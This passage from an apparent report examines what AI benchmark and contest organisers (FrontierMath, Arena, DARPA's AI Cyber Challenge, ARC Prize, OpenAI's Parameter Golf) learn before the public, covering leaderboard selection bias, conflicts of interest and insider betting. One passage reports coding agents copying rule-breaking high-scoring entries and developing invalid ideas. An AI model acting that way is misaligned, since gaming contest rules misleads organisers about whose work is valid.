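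The score is also the best evidence yet that OpenAI's models can do well on these problems without access to the answers. Epoch AI removed seven private problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen should remain if the terms of access did not change, and Astra missed at most one of them.

The comparison with Anthropic was less stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed Fable 5.1's score on the launch page from 87.8% to 78% within hours, and then to 83%. The page later showed 87.8% again. The largest change amounts to four problems out of 41, and Astra's own score did not change. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the figures were its best estimates.

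Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark avoids the problem of secret answers by using questions that nobody has answered. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a public list of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. No company can hold an answer key because none exists, and every developer can see the questions. This protection will weaken as people publish solutions and later models train on them. The benchmark may also understate a model's mathematical ability, because writing a computer-checkable proof can take far more work than finding the idea.

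### From measuring AI to building it

In April 2025, three months after the apology, Besiroglu and two other Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. FrontierMath had already raised the question of who could see a test, and the founding of Mechanize added the question of whether people who learn about AI by measuring it should use that knowledge to build it.

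Critics objected that Epoch AI had attracted donors and collaborators who wanted society to understand AI and prepare for it. Some of those who had supported it as a check on the industry felt that they had helped to train the industry's next suppliers. Epoch AI's researchers had learned in detail what models could not yet do, which a company that sells training tasks needs to know. Their skills also transfer directly, because benchmark problems and training exercises both consist of a task and an automatic way to mark it.

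The founders answer that automating work would bring enormous economic gains, so helping to achieve it is a good use of what they know. They can also point out that AI companies could already use most of Epoch AI's research because it is published. Researchers in other fields often move into industry, and a rule against it would make evaluation work much less attractive to talented people.

There is no evidence that the founders took secret problems or confidential results with them, so the case against them rests on what supporters had reason to expect. Donors who paid for public research on AI trends got it and have little to complain about. Mathematicians who wrote problems believing they would be used only to measure AI have a better complaint, but it is mainly about what Epoch AI said in 2024, and they would have it even if Mechanize did not exist.

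## Chatbot Arena: private tests and unequal data

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models. Unlike FrontierMath, which depends on questions that most developers have never seen, it needs no secret questions because its users write new ones every day. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and it is now a company that investors value at $3.1 billion. Arena tests unreleased models for many developers, and only Arena and the developer know a model's score until its release.

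### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It resembles the method CAISI used for DeepSeek, with an opposing model in place of a task. Each model i has a strength, π, and the probability that it beats model j is:

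P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A beats B in 6/8 (75%) of battles, and B beats C in 2/3 (67%). A should then beat C in 6/7 (86%), even if the two have never been paired.

Arena's software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into scores. As on CAISI's scale, each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so A's three-to-one odds of beating B equal a lead of about 191 points. The best models are much closer together than that. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of battles, which a user would hardly notice, but it can move a model several places up the table.

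### What Arena learns first

Developers test unreleased models on the site under code names. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared as "summit" and a Google DeepMind image model as "Nano Banana", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Users see the answers but not the maker's name or the model's overall rating.

LMArena (2025) published a policy that May on testing unreleased models. The organiser keeps each model in battles until its rating settles or the developer withdraws it. The organiser then privately sends the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removes the model from the site. If the developer never releases that version, its score never appears on the leaderboard.

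Arena can therefore compare competing companies' unreleased models on the same kinds of questions. It also knows how many versions each company is trying and which ones are abandoned. Its lead time lasts until the developer releases the model, and never ends for abandoned versions. Arena has a much shorter lead time on public models because it lists their scores as soon as they stabilize. The one exception in the 2025 policy is that a developer can ask to see its score a day before everyone else.

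Code names don't fully hide who made a model, because users can sometimes find out by asking it. Developers also know their own models' code names, which could help them organise votes for their own products. This is a known weakness of the design, but not a documented practice.

The questions and votes are also valuable because they show what people want from AI and which answers they like. For example, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Knowing this would help a developer decide which languages to work on. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025 and more than 10 million by June 2026.

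### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the team also collected about 5,800 battles directly from the site and asked each anonymous model who had made it. If a model consistently named one company, the team attributed it to that company. This method is approximate because models can be wrong about their origins.

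The team found 27 private variants of Meta's models before Llama 4 launched in April 2025. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The team found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. It collected data directly only from January to March 2025, so it would have missed private tests by companies preparing launches at other times.

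Developers also received very unequal amounts of data. Judging by their shares of battles, Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several causes contributed:

- A developer with more variants on the site collects more questions. When the team increased its own variants from one to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
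- Arena shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%.
- A developer that runs its own model sees every question Arena's users send to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

Arena also decides when to retire models. It officially listed 47 as retired, but the team found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

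Retiring a model can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models and changed the typical task halfway through. When they removed one model at that point, the final ranking changed, because the model's old results still counted but it had no battles on the new task. Similarly, a model that is good at Russian would rank too low if Arena retired it just before many more Russian speakers arrived.

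### What the data can do for a developer

To test whether Arena's data helps a model climb the leaderboard, the team trained three copies of a small language model from the Canadian developer Cohere. All three had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the data came from Arena battles, and the rest was Cohere's ordinary training data.

Each copy then answered 500 hard questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's organisers had built from users' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one. The team also tested the three copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

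| Arena's share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, so the extra training did not make the model better in general. The model might still have become more helpful in conversation, which a multiple-choice exam would not measure.

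Arena users often repeat old questions, which weakens the protection that new questions are supposed to give against this kind of preparation. Of the questions the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The experiment shows that a developer could benefit from the data, but it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI did. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers are using the data, because a high rank is so valuable. This may not be wrong, since LMArena's policy offers early data to developers "who wish to improve their models". The complaint is that some developers got much more of this help than others.

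### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Private testing can raise a developer's score even if the developer learns nothing from the data. Every rating is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score inflated by luck.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 1,290 and 1,310. The highest of the 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard errors too high, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1,320. A competitor with an equally good model and only one attempt can expect 1,300.

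| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit, for example three variants at a time. If a whole launch were also limited to three, the expected excess would fall from 20 points to about 8.

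The example assumes that the company chooses by Arena score alone. Meta may have had other reasons for its choice, and the researchers never saw its private variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of the effect with Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The second gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference in how much users liked the two versions.

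Choosing a version that users prefer can be legitimate, but customers benefit only if the company sells that version. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did very well on the leaderboard, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the released version to the site.

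### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organiser, LMArena, welcomed several of the paper's recommendations but disputed most of its main findings.

**The size of the selection effect.** LMArena objected to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. That number came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how widely the scores varied. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because 3,000 votes between evenly matched opponents give a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The 10-point standard error in the example above corresponds to about 1,200 votes. The paper also reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20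 variants in another.

LMArena said that the bias disappears as new users vote. If a variant's first 1,200 votes put it 20 points too high, another 2,000 unbiased votes would reduce the excess to about 7.5 points. But a developer gets most of its publicity on launch day, and LMArena had previously announced scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release. The launch-day score could therefore still have the full bias, with no new votes to reduce it.

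The criticism is that a developer allowed to pick the higher of two scores benefits from chance. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies of a model overlapped, so nothing was wrong with the scoring. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism.

LMArena said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles, rather than the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models and excludes those that are only open-weight. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

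**Preferential treatment.** LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes anonymous tests of unreleased models, so the practice was not secret. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the policy had not made this clear. A small laboratory could easily have read it and asked to test only one variant.

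LMArena said the 112% gain in the training experiment applied only to ArenaHard, where an AI model rather than a human picks the winner. This is a strong objection. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models well and still overrate one trained on very similar questions. The gain would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, and there is no evidence that human votes would have raised the model's score that much.

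LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that the largest companies often make the best models. This is a reasonable way to run a popular website, but it also gives the leading companies more data, which they can use to stay ahead.

Several employees of Cohere, a competing developer that had submitted models to Arena, co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in relatively few battles, and the paper's recommendations would help companies in Cohere's position. The paper discloses all this, and its other authors came from institutions such as Princeton, Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it. Cohere's involvement is a reason to check the paper's estimates carefully, but LMArena had at least as much at stake when it replied.

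### What changed afterwards

LMArena's policy of May 2025 adopted some of the recommendations. It allows every developer to test multiple unreleased variants. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models starting in June and all votes behind the public leaderboard starting in July, so that anyone could recalculate the ranking.

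LMArena did not adopt the two measures that would have limited selection most. It set no fixed limit on variants, and it still lets developers keep the scores of unreleased models private. The "provisional" label also does not apply to a developer that tests exactly ten variants, although the best score of the ten can still be about 15 points too high in the example above.

The policy continued to favour leading models. A new model gets a sampling weight of 5 until it has 3,000 votes, when its weight drops to 1. Models in the overall top ten get a weight of 3.

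The rules Arena (2026) published in April are stricter about models that are already public. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. The developer must also keep the model available through its programming interface for at least 30 days after launch, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. These rules make it harder to win a high rank with a model that customers cannot use. But unreleased models still appear under anonymous labels, and a variant joins the public ranking only if its developer decides to release it.

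### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena's private knowledge is now the basis of a business. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed analysis based on its users' votes. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so Arena depends on repeat business.

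Investors have put at least $450 million into LMArena. The company raised $100 million in May 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that Felicis and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the $150 million January round. Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed Venture Partners also took part. In October, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million round at the $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

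This creates two conflicts of interest. Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks, and a large customer that disliked its rank could spend less. Some of Arena's investors also own shares in developers. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, for instance, and Khosla Ventures invested early in OpenAI. Arena's unpublished scores could help these investors decide which developer to back next.

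There is no public evidence that Arena has improved a customer's score or shown investors the results of private tests. Releasing the votes makes it riskier to alter a public score because outsiders can recalculate it, but they cannot check the private tests this way.

Arena can also argue that paying customers make it more independent, since it no longer relies on a few donors or on free access to models. Its business depends mainly on its reputation for fairness, so favouring one customer would put the rest of its revenue at risk. This argument is weaker when all large customers want the same thing. For example, they might all like to keep unflattering scores private, and Arena's policy still lets them.

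### Betting on the leaderboard

People can also make money directly from Arena's rankings. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay out if a given event happens, and many contracts about the "best" AI model pay out based on Arena's leaderboard. In one market, 2,909 traders bet about $1 million on which company would have the highest score at noon on 31 January 2026, according to Struct's *will xai have the best ai model*. In November, similar contracts on two markets had attracted about $1.95 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*.

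Traders on Polymarket put Google's chance of leading the leaderboard at the end of November at 97.25%, so a bet against Google cost around 2.75 cents for each dollar it might pay. Someone at Arena who knew that a model stronger than Google's was about to join the leaderboard could have received about 36 times their stake, if they found enough people to bet against.

Some contracts depend even more directly on what Arena learns from private tests. Struct's *will meta have a 1 ai model this year* lists a bet on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with a score of at least 1,530. If Anthropic tested the model privately first, Arena's staff would have had a good idea of the answer before the public did. Anthropic's staff would too, since developers receive their own results.

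The markets have rules against this. A contract described in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bars employees of the organisation that supplies the result, and anyone with important non-public information, from trading. In March 2026 Polymarket clarified that users may not bet using stolen confidential information or on events they can influence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). Arena's staff could fall under both bans, because they hold unpublished ratings and run the system that determines when a score appears.

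There is no documented case of anyone at Arena betting on early results or passing them to someone who bet on them. The known cases involve people elsewhere. OpenAI fired an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report cited by S&P Global (2026). US authorities charged a Google engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, but the bets were on what people were searching for on Google (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). The engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September.

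Another case of suspected insider betting is closer to AI evaluation. Card Player relays a social media claim that a Polymarket user who won 22 of 23 bets on Google searches had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting the early release of Gemini 3.0. Even if that user had inside information, the release date could have come from Google rather than Arena.

The closest parallel to an evaluator's employee is an auditor, who also sees clients' secrets to check their claims. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an employee's alleged bets at one of the world's largest accounting firms. Arena's 2025 policy covers voting, data sharing and retirement in detail but has no rule about staff bets, although the company may have one in its employment contracts. According to S&P Global, prediction markets struggle to identify insiders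 unless the trading is obviously suspicious, so an Arena employee who placed a few small bets and lost some of them might never attract attention.

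## Prize challenges: what they reveal about methods and talent

Entrants in a prize challenge give the organiser their code, written plans and the names of their team members in the hope of winning. The organiser therefore learns much more about methods than Arena, which learns which models people prefer but not how anyone built them. The largest recent prize challenge of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research-funding agency, ran from 2023 to 2025.

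### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Each team had to build a "cyber reasoning system", software that finds security flaws in other software and repairs them without human help. The organisers planted new flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, so that the flaws could not have been in any language model's training data.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in prizes. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a written proposal. The seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal would get $2 million each and a year to improve their systems. The top three in the 2025 final would get a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

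The semifinal cut the field from 42 teams to seven. In the final, the seven systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to two points and a working patch up to six, and both values fell by half as the deadline approached. DARPA then multiplied a team's total on each challenge by:

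1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team lost only 6% of its points if half its submissions were accurate, but 32% if a quarter were. These penalties cost the security company Theori 16.3 points, and it finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won easily.

The formula let DARPA influence what the whole field worked on. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof, so teams spent two years working on repair, which DARPA considered the neglected half of the problem.

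### What the systems achieved

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results, and DARPA (2024) gives those of the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced 77% and 61% for the final because it had counted 70 planted flaws instead of 63. The teams also patched 11 of the real flaws, which nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

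Results rose from the semifinal to the final, but they are not directly comparable because the final used many more programs and DARPA had dropped a rule that held back systems better at patching flaws than at finding them. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs until it crashes and needs no AI. Language models still made a clear difference, since six of the seven systems each found seven to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed.

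DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, including a proof, a patch or an assessment of somebody else's bug report. The seven systems often found the same flaws, so the cost per distinct flaw was much higher, at about $5,000 (total spending of $359,000 in the final, divided by the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count). That is still cheap by the standards of professional security work, although it excludes the prizes and two years of development.

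### What DARPA knew first

DARPA started learning about the teams' methods long before the final. Every entrant had to describe its technical approach in writing, and the small businesses could submit up to 20 pages. After the semifinal, the seven finalists had to give DARPA their source code and a technical report. This gave DARPA a year to study seven of the best systems of their kind. During that year, the public could not see the systems, and the rules barred the teams from sharing their approaches with each other.

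DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled three unscored practice rounds, starting on 1 April. After each round, each team received its own data and would be disqualified if it shared that data before DARPA announced the final results. Until then, only the organisers could compare data from all seven teams.

The scored round was under way by 2 July, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025), and DARPA named the winners on 8 August. If the round ran without a break, DARPA had about a month's lead time on the final scores. Trail of Bits (2025) describes learning that its system had submitted the competition's largest patch, at over 300 lines. The company needed DARPA's data to know how its system compared with the others.

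The organisers also held details of real flaws in software that was in use. Zhang and colleagues write that DARPA's contractor, Kudu Dynamics, began reporting these to the software's maintainers shortly after the August event, so some may have gone unreported for several weeks. DARPA had much the same conflict of interest as the NSA, since other parts of the Pentagon could have exploited an unrepaired flaw. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone did.

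As far as is documented, DARPA used its knowledge to spread the technology. It offered the finalists another $1.4 million to repair important software and briefed industry groups on what the systems could do. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 more flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the money.

DARPA's data were less complete than its rules suggest. The organisers wanted to record every system's exchanges with language models. But teams uploaded these records selectively, and Zhang and colleagues often could not tell whether a system had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it had crashed. They attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, and think a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

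### What the developers got for their credits

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, along with technical support. Microsoft provided expertise and, for the semifinal, cloud computing. The rules barred all four companies from entering or sponsoring a team.

The systems made 1.9 million requests to language models in the final. Requests to commercial models went through the developers' own services, so a developer could in principle have seen what the public could not, which was how some of the world's best security researchers were using its product. No published account shows that any developer studied the requests or trained on them. DARPA would probably have welcomed some learning of this kind, because one of its stated aims was to encourage people to adapt AI models to security work.

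Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published two months after the final, cites the contest as evidence that AI had reached a turning point in security. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make its Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. It measured their progress on two outside benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, and did not mention using contest data. The documented benefit to Anthropic is therefore a public demonstration that its models were useful.

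The developers probably gained customers too. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams trained their own versions of open-source models, but only one used them in the final. To run most of the finalists' systems unmodified, users will have to pay a developer for access to its models.

### The duty to publish

DARPA required every finalist to release both its semifinal and final systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final. If a team did not, DARPA could publish the code itself. Four teams released their systems on the day of the awards, and all seven had done so by 22 September, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025).

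Anyone can now read the winning code, so DARPA has lost most of its advantage over outsiders. The Open Source Security Foundation says it hosts two tools that came out of the contest and helps develop them. Attackers can read the code too, but DARPA judged that defenders would gain more. The systems are hard to use as they stand because the teams designed them for large rented computer clusters, but Trail of Bits has published a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

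DARPA still knows some things that others do not:

- The 35 teams that lost in the semifinal did not have to publish anything, although DARPA had received their systems and written plans.
- Finalists that trained their own models had to give DARPA access to the training data, but did not have to release it.
- In August 2025 DARPA promised to publish the records of how the systems behaved within weeks. A version of Zhang and colleagues' study from April 2026 or later describes the competition data as still awaiting official release.

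The delay in releasing the data gave some researchers privileged access. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, directed the study, and several co-authors came from competing teams or from Kudu Dynamics. The researchers had the full database and met weekly with the organisers. They disclose this and showed their drafts to all seven teams, which is a fair way to handle it. But until DARPA releases the data, a losing team that disputes the analysis cannot redo it.

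### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs both a public contest and a testing service for developers. Its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The third, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games with no instructions. People find all of them fairly easy. Each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

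The foundation divides its puzzles by who can see them:

| Set | Who sees the questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and research |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and developers' servers during a test | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Ranking entries in the contest |

ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the semi-private questions, but accepts that some may leak over time. It looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, and releases a new benchmark roughly once a year. No ARC Prize sponsor owns the questions or gets special access to them, in contrast to OpenAI's arrangement with FrontierMath.

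ARC Prize's 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, and the organiser says that all the winning solutions are open source. In 2026 it added prizes for the best solutions that teams published halfway through the contest, so that competitors could use the leaders' ideas before it ended. This also shortens the organiser's lead on new methods from months to weeks, at least for the best entries.

### Checking scores before an announcement

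The testing service gives ARC Prize early knowledge of unreleased models. When it privately tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, the model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winner of that year's contest had scored 53.5%. Anyone at the foundation who saw the o3 results before OpenAI announced them knew that the state of the art had jumped and how much the jump cost.

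When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it now promises to publish the results no later than 30 days after the model's public release, and sponsors cannot delay publication further. The foundation also tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, so they should not expect the repeated private scoring that Arena offers.

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows why an independent result on launch day is valuable. OpenAI promoted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and declared that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. ARC Prize published two scores the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method of preserving the model's reasoning between steps. It scored 62.7% with the minimal software that ARC Prize uses for every developer. Readers had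 waited four months for the lower figure when OpenAI's o3 was tested on FrontierMath.

The second test setup followed a dispute in August, when OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% because the standard software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it needed a common method for fair comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A month later, it was reporting scores from both setups. OpenAI had a reasonable point about how customers use its models, though the change could look like giving in to a powerful developer. ARC Prize says in its testing policy, which now covers both setups, that it reports their results separately and labels them clearly.

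The foundation's written policy caps spending on a single test run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs of $26,000 and $19,000 for Astra's two results. The foundation may count runs differently for ARC-AGI-3, or it may have made an exception. Exceptions matter because more computing power can raise a score, so a developer held to the cap could fairly complain.

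### The founders' other laboratory

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize, also run Ndea, an AI laboratory they announced in January 2025. Ndea works on program synthesis, in which software writes a short program that explains a set of examples. Many entrants have used similar methods on ARC puzzles, so the contest produces research directly useful to Ndea.

Several things separate the two roles. ARC Prize is a non-profit with its own president, Greg Kamradt, and three outside academics review its testing policy. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a laboratory whose models the foundation tests, and must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory or publishing its results.

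This rule would stop Chollet and Knoop from grading Ndea's models, but it does not address what they might learn about Ndea's competitors. If ARC Prize never tests an Ndea model, the rule as written does not apply to their interest in Ndea. They could still take part in decisions about OpenAI's or Google's models and see unreleased results that would help Ndea decide what to research. They could also know what the next benchmark will measure before other laboratories do.

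There is no public sign that Ndea has benefited in this way, and publishing the winning solutions gives every laboratory the same access to the best methods. Chollet designed the original puzzles years before Ndea existed, so he did not create them to suit the company. A simple improvement would be to bar anyone with a stake in any AI laboratory from seeing results from unreleased models, though a small foundation might struggle without its founders' expertise.

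### Contests as job interviews

A contest shows its organiser things about a person that a CV doesn't, such as which ideas they try first, how they respond to failure, and whether they finish on time. DARPA could see that All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, had used AI to write over 90% of its code and still finished fourth. One of DARPA's stated aims for the contest was to attract "bright new minds" to security careers.

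AI developers have used contests to recruit. In October 2023 OpenAI launched its Preparedness Challenge, asking entrants to describe plausible ways to misuse its models with catastrophic results. It offered up to ten top entrants $25,000 each in credits and said it would look among the best for recruits to its new Preparedness team, which studies such dangers. OpenAI therefore learned from the entries about possible threats and about who was good at thinking of them.

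A more recent example is Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had to train the best possible language model in ten minutes on eight powerful chips, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *Parameter Golf* says the company planned to hire a small group of early-career researchers in June and that the contest might help entrants stand out. Top performers could get job interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*.

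More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions to the Parameter Golf contest. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* calls finding talent one of the contest's goals and says it showed who had "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". An employer would struggle to learn this from a CV. For example, one entrant combined several other people's improvements into a better model and used an AI coding agent to run a bulletin explaining the contest's progress to everyone else.

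Coding agents also make such evidence harder to interpret. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using them, and OpenAI says they made it harder to tell who deserved credit. Some agents copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules and kept developing the same invalid idea. A good result might therefore reflect an entrant's judgement, an agent's work or someone else's idea, although people who direct agents well may be exactly the people OpenAI wants to hire.

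OpenAI used both contests to look for recruits, but it has not said how many people it hired from either. Its review of Parameter Golf praises the entrants at length but gives no hiring figure, and no reliable outside count has appeared.

### What entrants get in return

OpenAI's terms for Parameter Golf favoured the company. Entrants had to publish their work under a licence that lets anyone use it, and they had no right to payment if OpenAI later used similar ideas. OpenAI could use their personal data to consider them for jobs, but any opportunity was at its "sole discretion", whatever their rank. A sponsor provided $1 million in computing credits, an average of less than $1,000 per participant.

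In exchange, OpenAI got the entrants' new methods for compressing models, handling capital letters and adapting a model during a test, and it saw how outsiders use coding agents in research. Even if ten of the 1,000 entrants got jobs, a generous guess for a "small" group, the other 99% contributed without being hired.

The openness of the contest makes this bargain fairer than it sounds. Entrants submitted their work on a public website, so Google or a start-up could study the same methods and recruit the same people. Unsuccessful applicants also keep a public example of their work to show other employers, which a normal job interview wouldn't give them. *What Leaders Can Learn From OpenAI's Hiring Challenge*, an article in *Inc.*, notes that OpenAI wanted people with unusual backgrounds. It gives the example of Will DePue, who dropped out of college, learned much of the subject from online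 videos and now leads a research team at OpenAI. An ordinary CV screening might reject someone with that background.

DARPA's finalists did better, because each had won at least $2 million by the time it had to publish its code, and the rules exempted intellectual property that a team had owned before the contest. Theori now sells a commercial version of its system, and Trail of Bits is working with the US Department of Health and Human Services, whose health research agency helped run the contest, to find flaws in medical devices. The teams that lost in the semifinal did worse, since DARPA saw their methods and most of the teams won nothing, but they could keep their code private.

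The most useful missing fact about a contest like Parameter Golf is how many people were hired through it. OpenAI would lose little by publishing that number, and it would help future entrants decide whether several weeks of unpaid work are worth the chance of a job.

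## Bug bounties and red-teaming contests: who holds the record of attacks

DARPA made its finalists publish their systems, but organisers of bug bounties and red-teaming contests rarely publish in full the working attacks that entrants give them. An organiser that keeps these reports knows which defences fail, on whose products, and who is good at breaking them. Software companies paid for such reports long before anyone offered money for breaking chatbots, so the best evidence of what organisers do with the reports comes from software.

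### The iPhone flaw at the Tianfu Cup

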